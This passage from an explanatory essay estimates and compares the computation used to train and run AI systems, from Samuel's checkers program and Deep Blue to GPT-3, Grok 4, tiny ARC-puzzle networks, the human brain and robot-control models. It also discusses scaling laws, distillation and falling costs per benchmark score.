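Training a language model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, because the training program also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. That makes six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175,000,000,000 × 300,000,000,000 = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

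This agrees with the 3,640 petaFLOP-days that Derek Jones quotes on his blog *The Shape of Code*. A petaFLOP-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

The estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is less certain because OpenAI has not published the model's size. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* reports that GPT-4 was trained on almost 13 trillion tokens. If it had 250 billion active parameters, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

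AlphaZero's developers did not publish a count of operations, but their other figures put a ceiling on it. *Learning to Play* describes matches in which the program ran on four of Google's first-generation AI chips. Each chip could do at most 92 trillion operations a second, on small whole numbers. At 80,000 positions a second, that leaves at most 4.6 billion operations for each position. The time allowance was three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, or about 195 seconds a move in a game of 60 moves, which comes to at most 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. For training, suppose that each of the 44 million games lasted 100 moves, counting both players, and that the program examined 800 positions for each:

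44,000,000 × 100 × 800 × 4,600,000,000 = 1.6 × 10²² operations

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate for any training run. The developers of the strongest models of late 2026 have not disclosed how much computation their training took. Epoch found that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some of those models may well have used more than Grok 4.

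| System | Training compute | Inference compute | Source and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | 1.1 to 1.4 × 10⁹ instructions | 1.2 × 10⁶ instructions a move | Samuel's timings, good to perhaps a factor of two |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | no comparable figure, because people wrote most of its evaluation function | 5 × 10¹⁴ instructions a move | Moravec; almost three times higher on Hsu's figures |
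| AlphaZero (chess), 2017 | up to 1.6 × 10²² operations | up to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a move | ceilings, calculated from the speed of the chips |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for 10,000 tokens | training from Derek Jones, inference from the formula; good to about a factor of two |
| GPT-4, 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for 10,000 tokens | both assume 250 billion active parameters; could be several times too high or too low |
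| Largest language models in use in 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for 10,000 tokens | training from Epoch AI; inference assumes 100 billion to 1 trillion active parameters |

From Deep Blue onwards, the inference figures differ by a factor of about a hundred at most, and the highest is for a chess program. The training figures differ far more. Training Grok 4 took at least 30,000 times as much computation as training AlphaZero, and about 400,000 trillion times as much as Samuel's program needed to learn checkers.

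Some of that difference comes from when the systems were built. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that. Developers used more computation as chips got cheaper and budgets grew, whatever the task. The trend was clearer for language and vision systems than for game-playing systems, which showed no consistent pattern.

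Comparing systems from nearly the same years is more informative. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. GPT-3 took about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of the training costs, $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Learning one board game from scratch therefore took about as much computation as learning to write passable English on almost any subject, and possibly more money.

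The comparison favors GPT-3, however, because it leaves out the thinking people did to write the text GPT-3 learned from. AlphaGo Zero had to produce its own training games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which trained similar programs on Connect Four and Pentago, notes that generating the games takes much more computation than learning from them.

### What more training buys

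Developers were willing to pay for ever larger training runs largely because they could predict the result. Researchers measure a language model's errors by its loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws* gives the formula that Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020:

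L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of small training runs. The same form holds for the number of parameters and the amount of training text, with different constants. The formula for compute assumes that the developer increases all three together.

Kaplan and colleagues measured α at about 0.05 for compute, so doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a reduction of about 3.4%. The formula gives these results for a model that starts with a loss of 2, an invented but plausible value.

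| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 2× | 1.93 | 14.5% |
| 10× | 1.78 | 16.8% |
| 100× | 1.59 | 20.4% |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 24.3% |

An improvement that looks small for a thousand times the computation can still matter, because the last few percent of prediction depend on abilities that make a model useful, such as following an argument or knowing who did what. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. It also can't hold indefinitely, since no model can predict text perfectly.

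*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with computation. Jones trained about 200 small AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, on which a program called MoHex plays perfectly, so he could measure how far each network was from perfect play. In the range where training helps, ten times the compute added 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

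In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. At the same rate, an 11 × 11 board would take 49 times as long, or about six days. The rules fit in a sentence and are the same on every board. Hex is another bounded task that soon takes more than a little compute as the board grows, at least with this method and this standard of play.

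Jones noticed that a simpler game gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as their compute allows, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two thirds of the time. He wondered whether skill at Hex might amount to having more strategies to choose from, but said he would treat the match as a coincidence until someone found it in other games.

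### Training more or working longer

A developer can also improve a system by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Jones tested this by letting his trained Hex programs search from 1 to 512 positions per move. He found that a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position. For example, a program that needs to examine 450 positions per move would need only about 30 after ten times the training.

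The result surprised him, because he had expected computation during play to be much more effective. On reflection, he decided that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the program might meet.

Whether extra training reduces total computation depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training took T operations and each move takes I. Ten times the training adds 9T operations and cuts the operations per move by fourteen fifteenths, so it reduces the total after about 9.6 × T / I moves. Extra training therefore makes sense for a program that will play millions of people, while a program that will play only one match should search more instead.

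Language models allow a similar trade. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes a common form, in which a developer trains a smaller model on more text than would be ideal for its size. Training then takes more computation, but the model takes less to run because it has fewer parameters. The trade can also go the other way, since a weaker model can compensate by writing more working. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many.

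The models differ less in FLOP than in tokens, because the weaker ones are smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a single inference usually takes about the square root of the training compute. GPT-3 roughly fits this rule, since the square root of its training compute is 5.6 × 10¹¹ and it uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the rule held for the models tested on GPQA, the weaker ones would use about a third as much computation per token, so they would need only four or five times as many FLOP to reach the same score.

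Reasoning models made the trade much more important. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much.

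If Ord is right, reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation to improve a model, and much of the benefit of reasoning models comes from computation that must be repeated for every answer. Epoch doubted that the evidence was strong enough. Ord had to read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, and such trends often depend on details. He found a similar pattern in later OpenAI models, but those charts have the same weaknesses. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a better rate for ordinary training on text, where using ten times the computation per answer has the same effect as using about three to ten times the computation in training.

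By 2026 a single problem could take as much computation as a large training run once had. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens before they had their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, which is only a guess, the output alone took:

2 × 100,000,000,000 × 130,000,000,000 = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

That is more computation than AlphaZero's chess training used, and about a twelfth of what GPT-3's training used. It excludes the computation needed to process everything the agents read, which may have been far greater. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

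*Train once, deploy many*, also from Epoch, estimates that developers can substitute between training computation and computation at run time only over a few orders of magnitude. A small model that lacks the relevant knowledge can write out many steps of reasoning and still be wrong.

### Sharing out the training

The table's training figures are the computation used to make each system once. Moravec explained in 1998 that counting all of it toward each use would be misleading, because a robot, unlike an animal, can copy what another robot has learned. He expected large computers at the factory to do the learning and small ones in the robots to use the results. He gave the text and speech programs of the time as examples, since each customer's copy was "born" fully educated.

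A fairer count divides the training compute T by the number of uses n and adds the inference compute I:

computation per use = T / n + I

The result depends heavily on n for a model that has Grok 4's training compute and uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer.

| Answers over the model's life | Training per answer | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
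| 365 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 trillion | 5 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |

If 100 million people ask a model ten questions a day for a year, it gives 365 billion answers. At that level of use, training accounts for less than half of the total compute, and the enormous gap in training compute is almost nothing per answer. Epoch's *Trading off compute in training and inference* notes that developers often spend much more on running a model over its life than on training it.

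The comparison depends on which game program one picks. At 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, an answer takes about six times as much computation as one of Deep Blue's moves, a difference within the error of the estimates. It takes a twentieth of the upper bound for AlphaZero, and almost 3 billion times as much as one of Samuel's moves. Including the training of Samuel's program hardly changes this. Spread over 1,000 games of 30 moves each, training would add less than 50,000 instructions to the 1.2 million used for each move.

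Pocket Fritz 4, a more efficient chess program, ran on a phone at 528 million clock cycles a second. At three minutes a move, it used about 10¹¹ cycles per move, or about 1/36,000 of the computation the language model used for its answer.

However, a chess move and a 10,000-token answer require different amounts of work. One rough way to compare them is by how long each would take a person. This comparison assumes that a person would need an hour to produce one of the model's answers, three minutes for a chess move, and 30 seconds for a checkers move, which is how long Samuel's program took.

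| System | Computation per move or answer | Computation per hour of a person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| Pocket Fritz 4 | 1 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Deep Blue | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Language model, training included | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

On this count, the language model uses less computation than Deep Blue, about 1,700 times as much as the phone and more than 20 million times as much as Samuel's program. If its answer saves only ten minutes instead of an hour, all its ratios are six times higher. Language models therefore still use thousands or millions of times as much computation as efficient game programs, but not the many trillions of times that the raw training figures suggested. The quality of the work also differs between rows. Pocket Fritz beat masters, while Samuel's program lost all its games against the best players, and a language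 model's hour of work may contain a mistake that a person has to find.

One can also divide a system's training computation by the number of different tasks it can do. If Grok 4 can do 10,000 kinds of task, its training comes to 5 × 10²² FLOP for each, about three times the upper bound for AlphaZero's chess training, which produced one skill. The number 10,000 is arbitrary, since there is no settled way to count tasks. For example, writing a letter to a landlord and writing one to a bank could count as one task or two.

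The average is also a poor guide to how much computation one skill would need by itself. A model trained only to write letters to landlords would still have to learn English, some law and a lot about flats and money, and nearly all of that would be useful for other tasks. Training it might take a large part of the full amount of computation, and adding letters to banks afterwards would take very little more. Samuel's checkers program, by contrast, could acquire all its knowledge of the game in ten hours on the IBM 704, but none of that knowledge would help with writing letters.

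## Evidence that general reasoning could still be made cheap

If a program does a task with a certain amount of computation, that amount is enough, but a better program might need far less. In the twelve years between Deep Blue and Pocket Fritz 4, the computation behind a top-rank chess move fell about five-thousandfold, to what a phone could manage. Someone who thinks reasoning needs little computation can therefore argue that today's language models, like Deep Blue, use far more than necessary, and that programs able to reason as well on a phone will follow. McCarthy thought in 1976 that the computers of his day were already fast enough. Nobody has proved that open-ended reasoning needs anything close to the computation language models use, so the best available evidence is how far the computation required for reasoning has fallen and what it took to reduce it.

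### The falling price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the price of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025 on three tests. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions, another test uses problems modelled on the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix bugs in real software. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it had used on the test by the lowest token price available at the time. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on the science questions and about twelvefold a year on the mathematics. They had so few models for the software test that the data are compatible with no fall in price.

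A falling price doesn't necessarily mean less computation, because chips get cheaper and companies cut their profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at models that anyone may download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the machines. On the science questions, the price for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of the same performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which leaves:

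4.6 × 0.7 = 3.2

So the computation needed for a fixed score fell roughly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this is close to two other estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year.

If the threefold yearly fall continues, an answer that takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ in ten years, less than Pocket Fritz used for one move. In about 19 years it would take no more than Samuel's checkers program used for one move on the IBM 704.

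Some of the same data suggest that the fall in price slows down. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped the models by their science scores, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest band only 1.7-fold. This may mean that an ability gets cheaper quickly when it is new and slowly once developers have used up the easy savings. It may also mean that few developers try to make weak models cheaper. The threefold figure holds only for the best-value models. Across all the downloadable models, the estimate on the science questions showed no clear improvement after allowing for cheaper hardware.

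Other measurements show prices falling much faster, and give much wider ranges. Epoch AI reported in early 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they counted the tokens that reasoning models use to work through a problem. The method of fitting the trend also makes a large difference. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* fitted a line to the results of one programming test in three standard ways and got halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months. The first is equivalent to a 31-fold fall each year, and the last to a fall of more than 3,000-fold.

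MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least training compute used so far to reach each level of ability. It estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold a year in an older estimate covering 2012 to 2023. According to a reply on LessWrong, this is an overestimate. One likely reason is that a newer model can learn from text that an older, larger model wrote. Its developer then needs less computation, but only because somebody else has already trained the larger model.

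These figures are all for matching a score that some model has already reached. The cost of running the best model at the time rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both trends can happen at once. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

In February 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch expected the fast decline to continue for a while but gave two reasons it might not. Models below a certain number of parameters are probably too small for strong general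 ability, however they are trained. Small models also tend to do better on tests than on other work, so their scores may overstate their ability.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Developers often make models that take little computation to run by distillation, in which they train a small model to reproduce a large model's written working on many problems. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1, and published the small models' scores alongside those of larger ones. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model in 2024, was certainly many times larger than the smallest of these models, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

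| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The smallest model solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o. School mathematics requires few facts but long chains of careful steps, which a small network can evidently learn to write. On the four-choice science questions, which require specialist knowledge, the same model did not do much better than guessing.

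This difference is the best argument for the "cognitive core" that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in 2025. It would be a model of perhaps a few billion parameters that lacks most of the encyclopaedic knowledge of today's models but can still reason, use tools and look up missing facts. He thought that today's models are so large partly because they memorise a great deal of poor text from the internet.

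By the usual formula, a core with 2 billion parameters would write a 10,000-token answer with:

2 × 2,000,000,000 × 10,000 = 4 × 10¹³ FLOP

That is a fiftieth of the figure for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and less than a tenth of the computation Deep Blue used for one move. Looking things up would reduce the saving, because the core has to read what it finds. Reading 90,000 tokens of documents for each answer would raise the total tenfold, to a fifth of what the large model uses. A weaker model also tends to write out more steps to reach the same result.

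The harder problem is getting the core to look up the right facts. A planner for the monkey and the bananas fails because its input leaves out the fact that the box is glued to the floor, and a search engine would help only if something prompted the program to check. People think to check such things because of background knowledge that they are hardly aware of using. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI systems, judged that the reasoning of current models is "tied to model knowledge", and listed separating the two among the ideas that researchers still lacked. The cognitive core may be possible, but Karpathy offered it as a forecast, and the distilled models show only that competition mathematics takes much less stored knowledge than most other subjects.

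The small models also depend heavily on the large ones. DeepSeek trained another model of 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. A fair estimate of the computation behind the distilled model therefore includes a share of R1's training, though that share may be tiny, since one set of examples can train any number of small models. Similarly, a pupil can learn in a week a proof that took mathematicians a century to find. The distilled models leave open how much computation it takes to develop general reasoning in the first place.

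### What the ARC puzzles cost

Costs are easier to compare when very different systems attempt the same test. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. In a typical puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, and most people can solve them without special knowledge. A solver usually gets two attempts.

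In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, far above any earlier system, by making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and writing about 57 million tokens in the process. Gundlach and colleagues give the price as about $3,000 a puzzle. If o3 had 100 billion active parameters, which is a guess, one puzzle took:

2 × 100,000,000,000 × 57,000,000 = 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Deep Blue could have played about 20,000 moves with that.

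Within a year, networks thousands of times smaller solved almost half of the puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3%. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It scored 45%, higher than DeepSeek-R1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The tiny model gets by with few parameters because it uses them many times. It takes in the whole puzzle at once, x, and keeps two sets of numbers, a current answer y and a scratchpad z. The same two-layer network f updates both:

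z ← f(z, y + x), several times in a row

y ← f(y, z), once

The program repeats this for up to 16 improvement steps. During training, it compares y with the correct answer after each step and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to correct partly wrong answers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is similar but uses two separate networks, one for each set of numbers (*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, 2026).

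Suppose that each improvement step consists of three rounds, and each round updates the scratchpad four times and the answer once. The program then runs the network 15 times in a step and 240 times in all. The largest grids have 30 × 30 = 900 squares, and the network treats each square as a token:

2 × 7,000,000 × 900 × 240 = 3 × 10¹² FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the computation for one Deep Blue move, but 240 times as much as one pass through the network. Even a small model can need a lot of computation. ARC Prize describes an even smaller system, CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples, and it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 at about 20 minutes a puzzle on a consumer graphics card. At the card's top speed of roughly 3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, that is at most 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per puzzle, about 17 times what a language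 model with 100 billion active parameters uses for a long answer.

Most of these systems use far more computation to learn than to answer, and they have to learn again for new puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes one of the cheapest. A small network trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the public puzzles and the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, but not the test answers. Each puzzle gets its own set of adjustable numbers, which come to represent its rule. For the 400 puzzles of the public test, 67 cents works out to less than a fifth of a cent per puzzle, nearly two million times less than OpenAI spent per puzzle on o3. The difference in computation is smaller, because OpenAI's price covers more than arithmetic.

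| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Computation per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | 87.5% | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, if it has 100 billion active parameters |
| CompressARC | 20% | up to 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, all of it training |
| Vakde | 44% | up to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, training included |

The comparison would be fairer if the scores matched, because the last puzzles to be solved are usually the hardest. The test sets were also different, since o3 faced one that outsiders can't see and Vakde used the public one. The table does show that a system trained only for this kind of puzzle can solve many of them with less than a thousandth of o3's computation.

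### What the tiny networks can't do

o3 can work on a puzzle and then write a letter to a landlord, but each of the tiny networks handles only one kind of grid. The Sudoku network in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, the 2025 paper that introduced the design, was trained on 1,000 examples. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested that network on both 9 × 9 and 4 × 4 puzzles. It solved 63.5% of the 9 × 9 puzzles but none of the 4 × 4 ones, which most children find easier. A person who has learned Sudoku can apply the rule against repeating a digit in a row to a grid of any size, but what the network had learned did not carry over to the smaller grid.

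The same limit appears when the puzzles change. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how developers multiply ARC's few examples, up to 1,000 times per puzzle, by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. The training puzzles also contain most of the necessary ideas, and Vakde says they contain every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a Tiny Recursive Model trained on a different collection of 1,600 puzzles, with three examples for each, scored 7.43% overall and 0.03% on puzzles about putting things in order. Two general language models with about 30 billion parameters beat both small networks in that experiment without any training on the puzzles.

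The small networks also do poorly on harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, combines several rules in each puzzle, and the Tiny Recursive Model scored 8% on it. After a year of refinement, its successors in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several such designs with an ordinary network that lacks the repeated updates. The repeated updates helped a great deal on Sudoku and mazes, but the ordinary network was already competitive on ARC-AGI-1, and no system in the comparison reached 12% on ARC-AGI-2. So the repeated updates probably explain less of the success on ARC than training on the test puzzles' own examples does.

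A program with no neural network can cost even less to run. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built one that searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor, or $0.000035, per puzzle. At a few billion instructions a second, that is about as much computation as Pocket Fritz used for one move. The search relies on pattern-matchers for things people notice in pictures, which Case and Danger wrote themselves, so people supplied the vocabulary, as they did for STRIPS.

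### ARC in 2026

During 2026 general models caught up in efficiency. The ARC Prize contest gives every team the same limited hardware and no internet connection. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one leading entry, which ran a downloadable language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Copies of the model wrote small programs, tested them on the example pairs and revised them.

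The entry scored 87.22% within a limit of twelve hours. If it had to attempt all 240 puzzles in the contest's two hidden sets, it had about 12 minutes on one of its four processors for each puzzle. In December 2024, a similar score on the easier ARC-AGI-1 had cost $3,000 a puzzle. This is the clearest example of a given ability becoming cheaper, even though the test got harder in the meantime.

Frieder's system depended at every stage on a large language model trained on an enormous amount of text. He shrank the model by removing parts of the network, storing the remaining numbers less precisely, and training the result to imitate the original. He credits the score to the combination of many such choices. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, so the small approach had improved a lot but was still far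 behind.

The scores may overstate what the models can do. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's numbering of colours in its working, although it had been told nothing about colours. It had evidently seen many ARC puzzles in training. ARC Prize concluded that models were probably overfitting to the format, that is, adapting to this kind of puzzle in a way that wouldn't carry over to others, but could not say how much this had helped them.

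ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, is closer to open-ended work because players must discover the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize (2026) released it in March, people could finish every game and the best AI systems scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, in a run that cost about $19,000 and used software that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With plainer software, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting, and 35.2% for almost $50,000 with reasoning switched off. Thinking more before each move made the whole run cheaper, probably because the model wasted fewer moves.

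ARC Prize warned that the games have fixed mechanics and goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A player doesn't know the rules at first, but a designer has written them, and the game shows whether each level is complete. The warning applies to the whole series, so a falling price on ARC is evidence about bounded tasks, though these are much less simple than checkers.

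### What the brain suggests

The human brain is the one system that everybody accepts as a general reasoner, so its computation is a natural comparison for a language model's. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimated the brain's computation from its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing does about as much work as one multiplication and addition, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Moravec's estimate from the retina, 100 trillion instructions a second, is at the bottom of this range.

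Thirty years are about a billion seconds, so by Erdil's figures growing up and learning to reason takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about as much as the lower figure, training GPT-4 slightly more than the upper one, and training Grok 4 at least 50 times the upper one. Erdil argues that evolution doesn't count as extra training, because the human genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections. It can specify only the brain's general design and the way it learns. If that is right, the brain must learn by better methods than language models do, since it reaches general competence with much less text and probably less computation. This is good evidence that developers could still greatly reduce the computation needed for training.

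The evidence is much weaker for running costs. In an hour, the brain performs:

3,600 × 10¹⁴ to 3,600 × 10¹⁶ = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A long answer from a language model takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, including a share of the training compute. If the answer replaces an hour of a person's thinking, the model already uses between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computation the brain would use in that hour.

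Erdil recommends the fullest study of the question, Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gives an even wider range. Carlsmith compared several methods, including scaling up from the retina as Moravec had done. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, and considered figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Even at the lowest of these rates, an hour of brain activity would take about ten times as much computation as the language model's answer.

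One can reply that most of the brain is busy with seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and reasoning uses only a little of it. Two measurements seem to support this, the first being how slowly people think. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. A fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. The senses, by contrast, take in around a billion bits a second. If thought handles so little information, perhaps it needs little computation.

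But the number of bits in an answer measures how many possibilities there were, not how much computation it took to choose among them. A chess move is a choice among about 35 possibilities, or about 5 bits. Deep Blue took three minutes over each move, so it produced about 0.03 bits a second while doing as much computation as an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS. Schaeffer's team examined 10¹⁴ positions to establish that checkers is a draw, and a choice between a win, a loss and a draw is less than two bits. Zheng and Meister themselves treat the gap between the brain's huge machinery and its slow output as an unsolved puzzle.

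The brain also uses little energy, about 20 watts. A 2025 review by Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, *The Metabolic Costs of Cognition*, estimated that demanding mental work uses only about 5% more energy than rest, or roughly one extra watt. ARC Prize calculated that the electricity to power a player's brain through a 90-minute session of ARC-AGI-3 would cost 0.6 cents.

Part of the explanation is that nerve cells are very efficient. Erdil compares the brain's speed to that of an H100, an AI chip that draws up to 700 watts. On that comparison, the brain would do similar work on about a thirty-fifth of the power, so its low energy use doesn't mean it performs few operations. The 5% is also the difference between a brain working on a problem and a brain at rest. People at rest daydream, remember and plan, and the brain may redirect some of this activity to a problem when one comes up. Its energy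 use would then hardly change, however much of the brain was working on the problem.

Even if reasoning needed only the extra 5%, that would not be a small amount of computation. A twentieth of Erdil's range is 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. An hour at that rate takes between 5 and 500 times as much computation as the language model's answer, and at least 10 billion times as much as one of Samuel's moves.

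## Whether perception and movement need more computation than reasoning

Moravec's paradox could hold even if general reasoning takes a great deal of computation, as long as perception and movement take more. In 1988 nobody could test this by counting operations, because no machine could see or move well enough. By 2026 some robots could do simple household and factory work, and researchers had estimated how much computation their control programs used.

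### Training a robot

The leading robot-control programs are now neural networks much like language models. One common kind, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces movements instead of words. Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and pictures, then train it on recordings of robots at work.

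Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 systems, the latest from mid-2025, that had handled objects with real robots. Here are four of them beside two language models.

| Model | Developer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 2023 | Google DeepMind | 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Helix, 2025 | Figure AI | 8.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| π0.5, 2025 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| GR00T N1.5, 2025 | NVIDIA | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
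| GPT-3 (language), 2020 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Grok 4 (language), 2025 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

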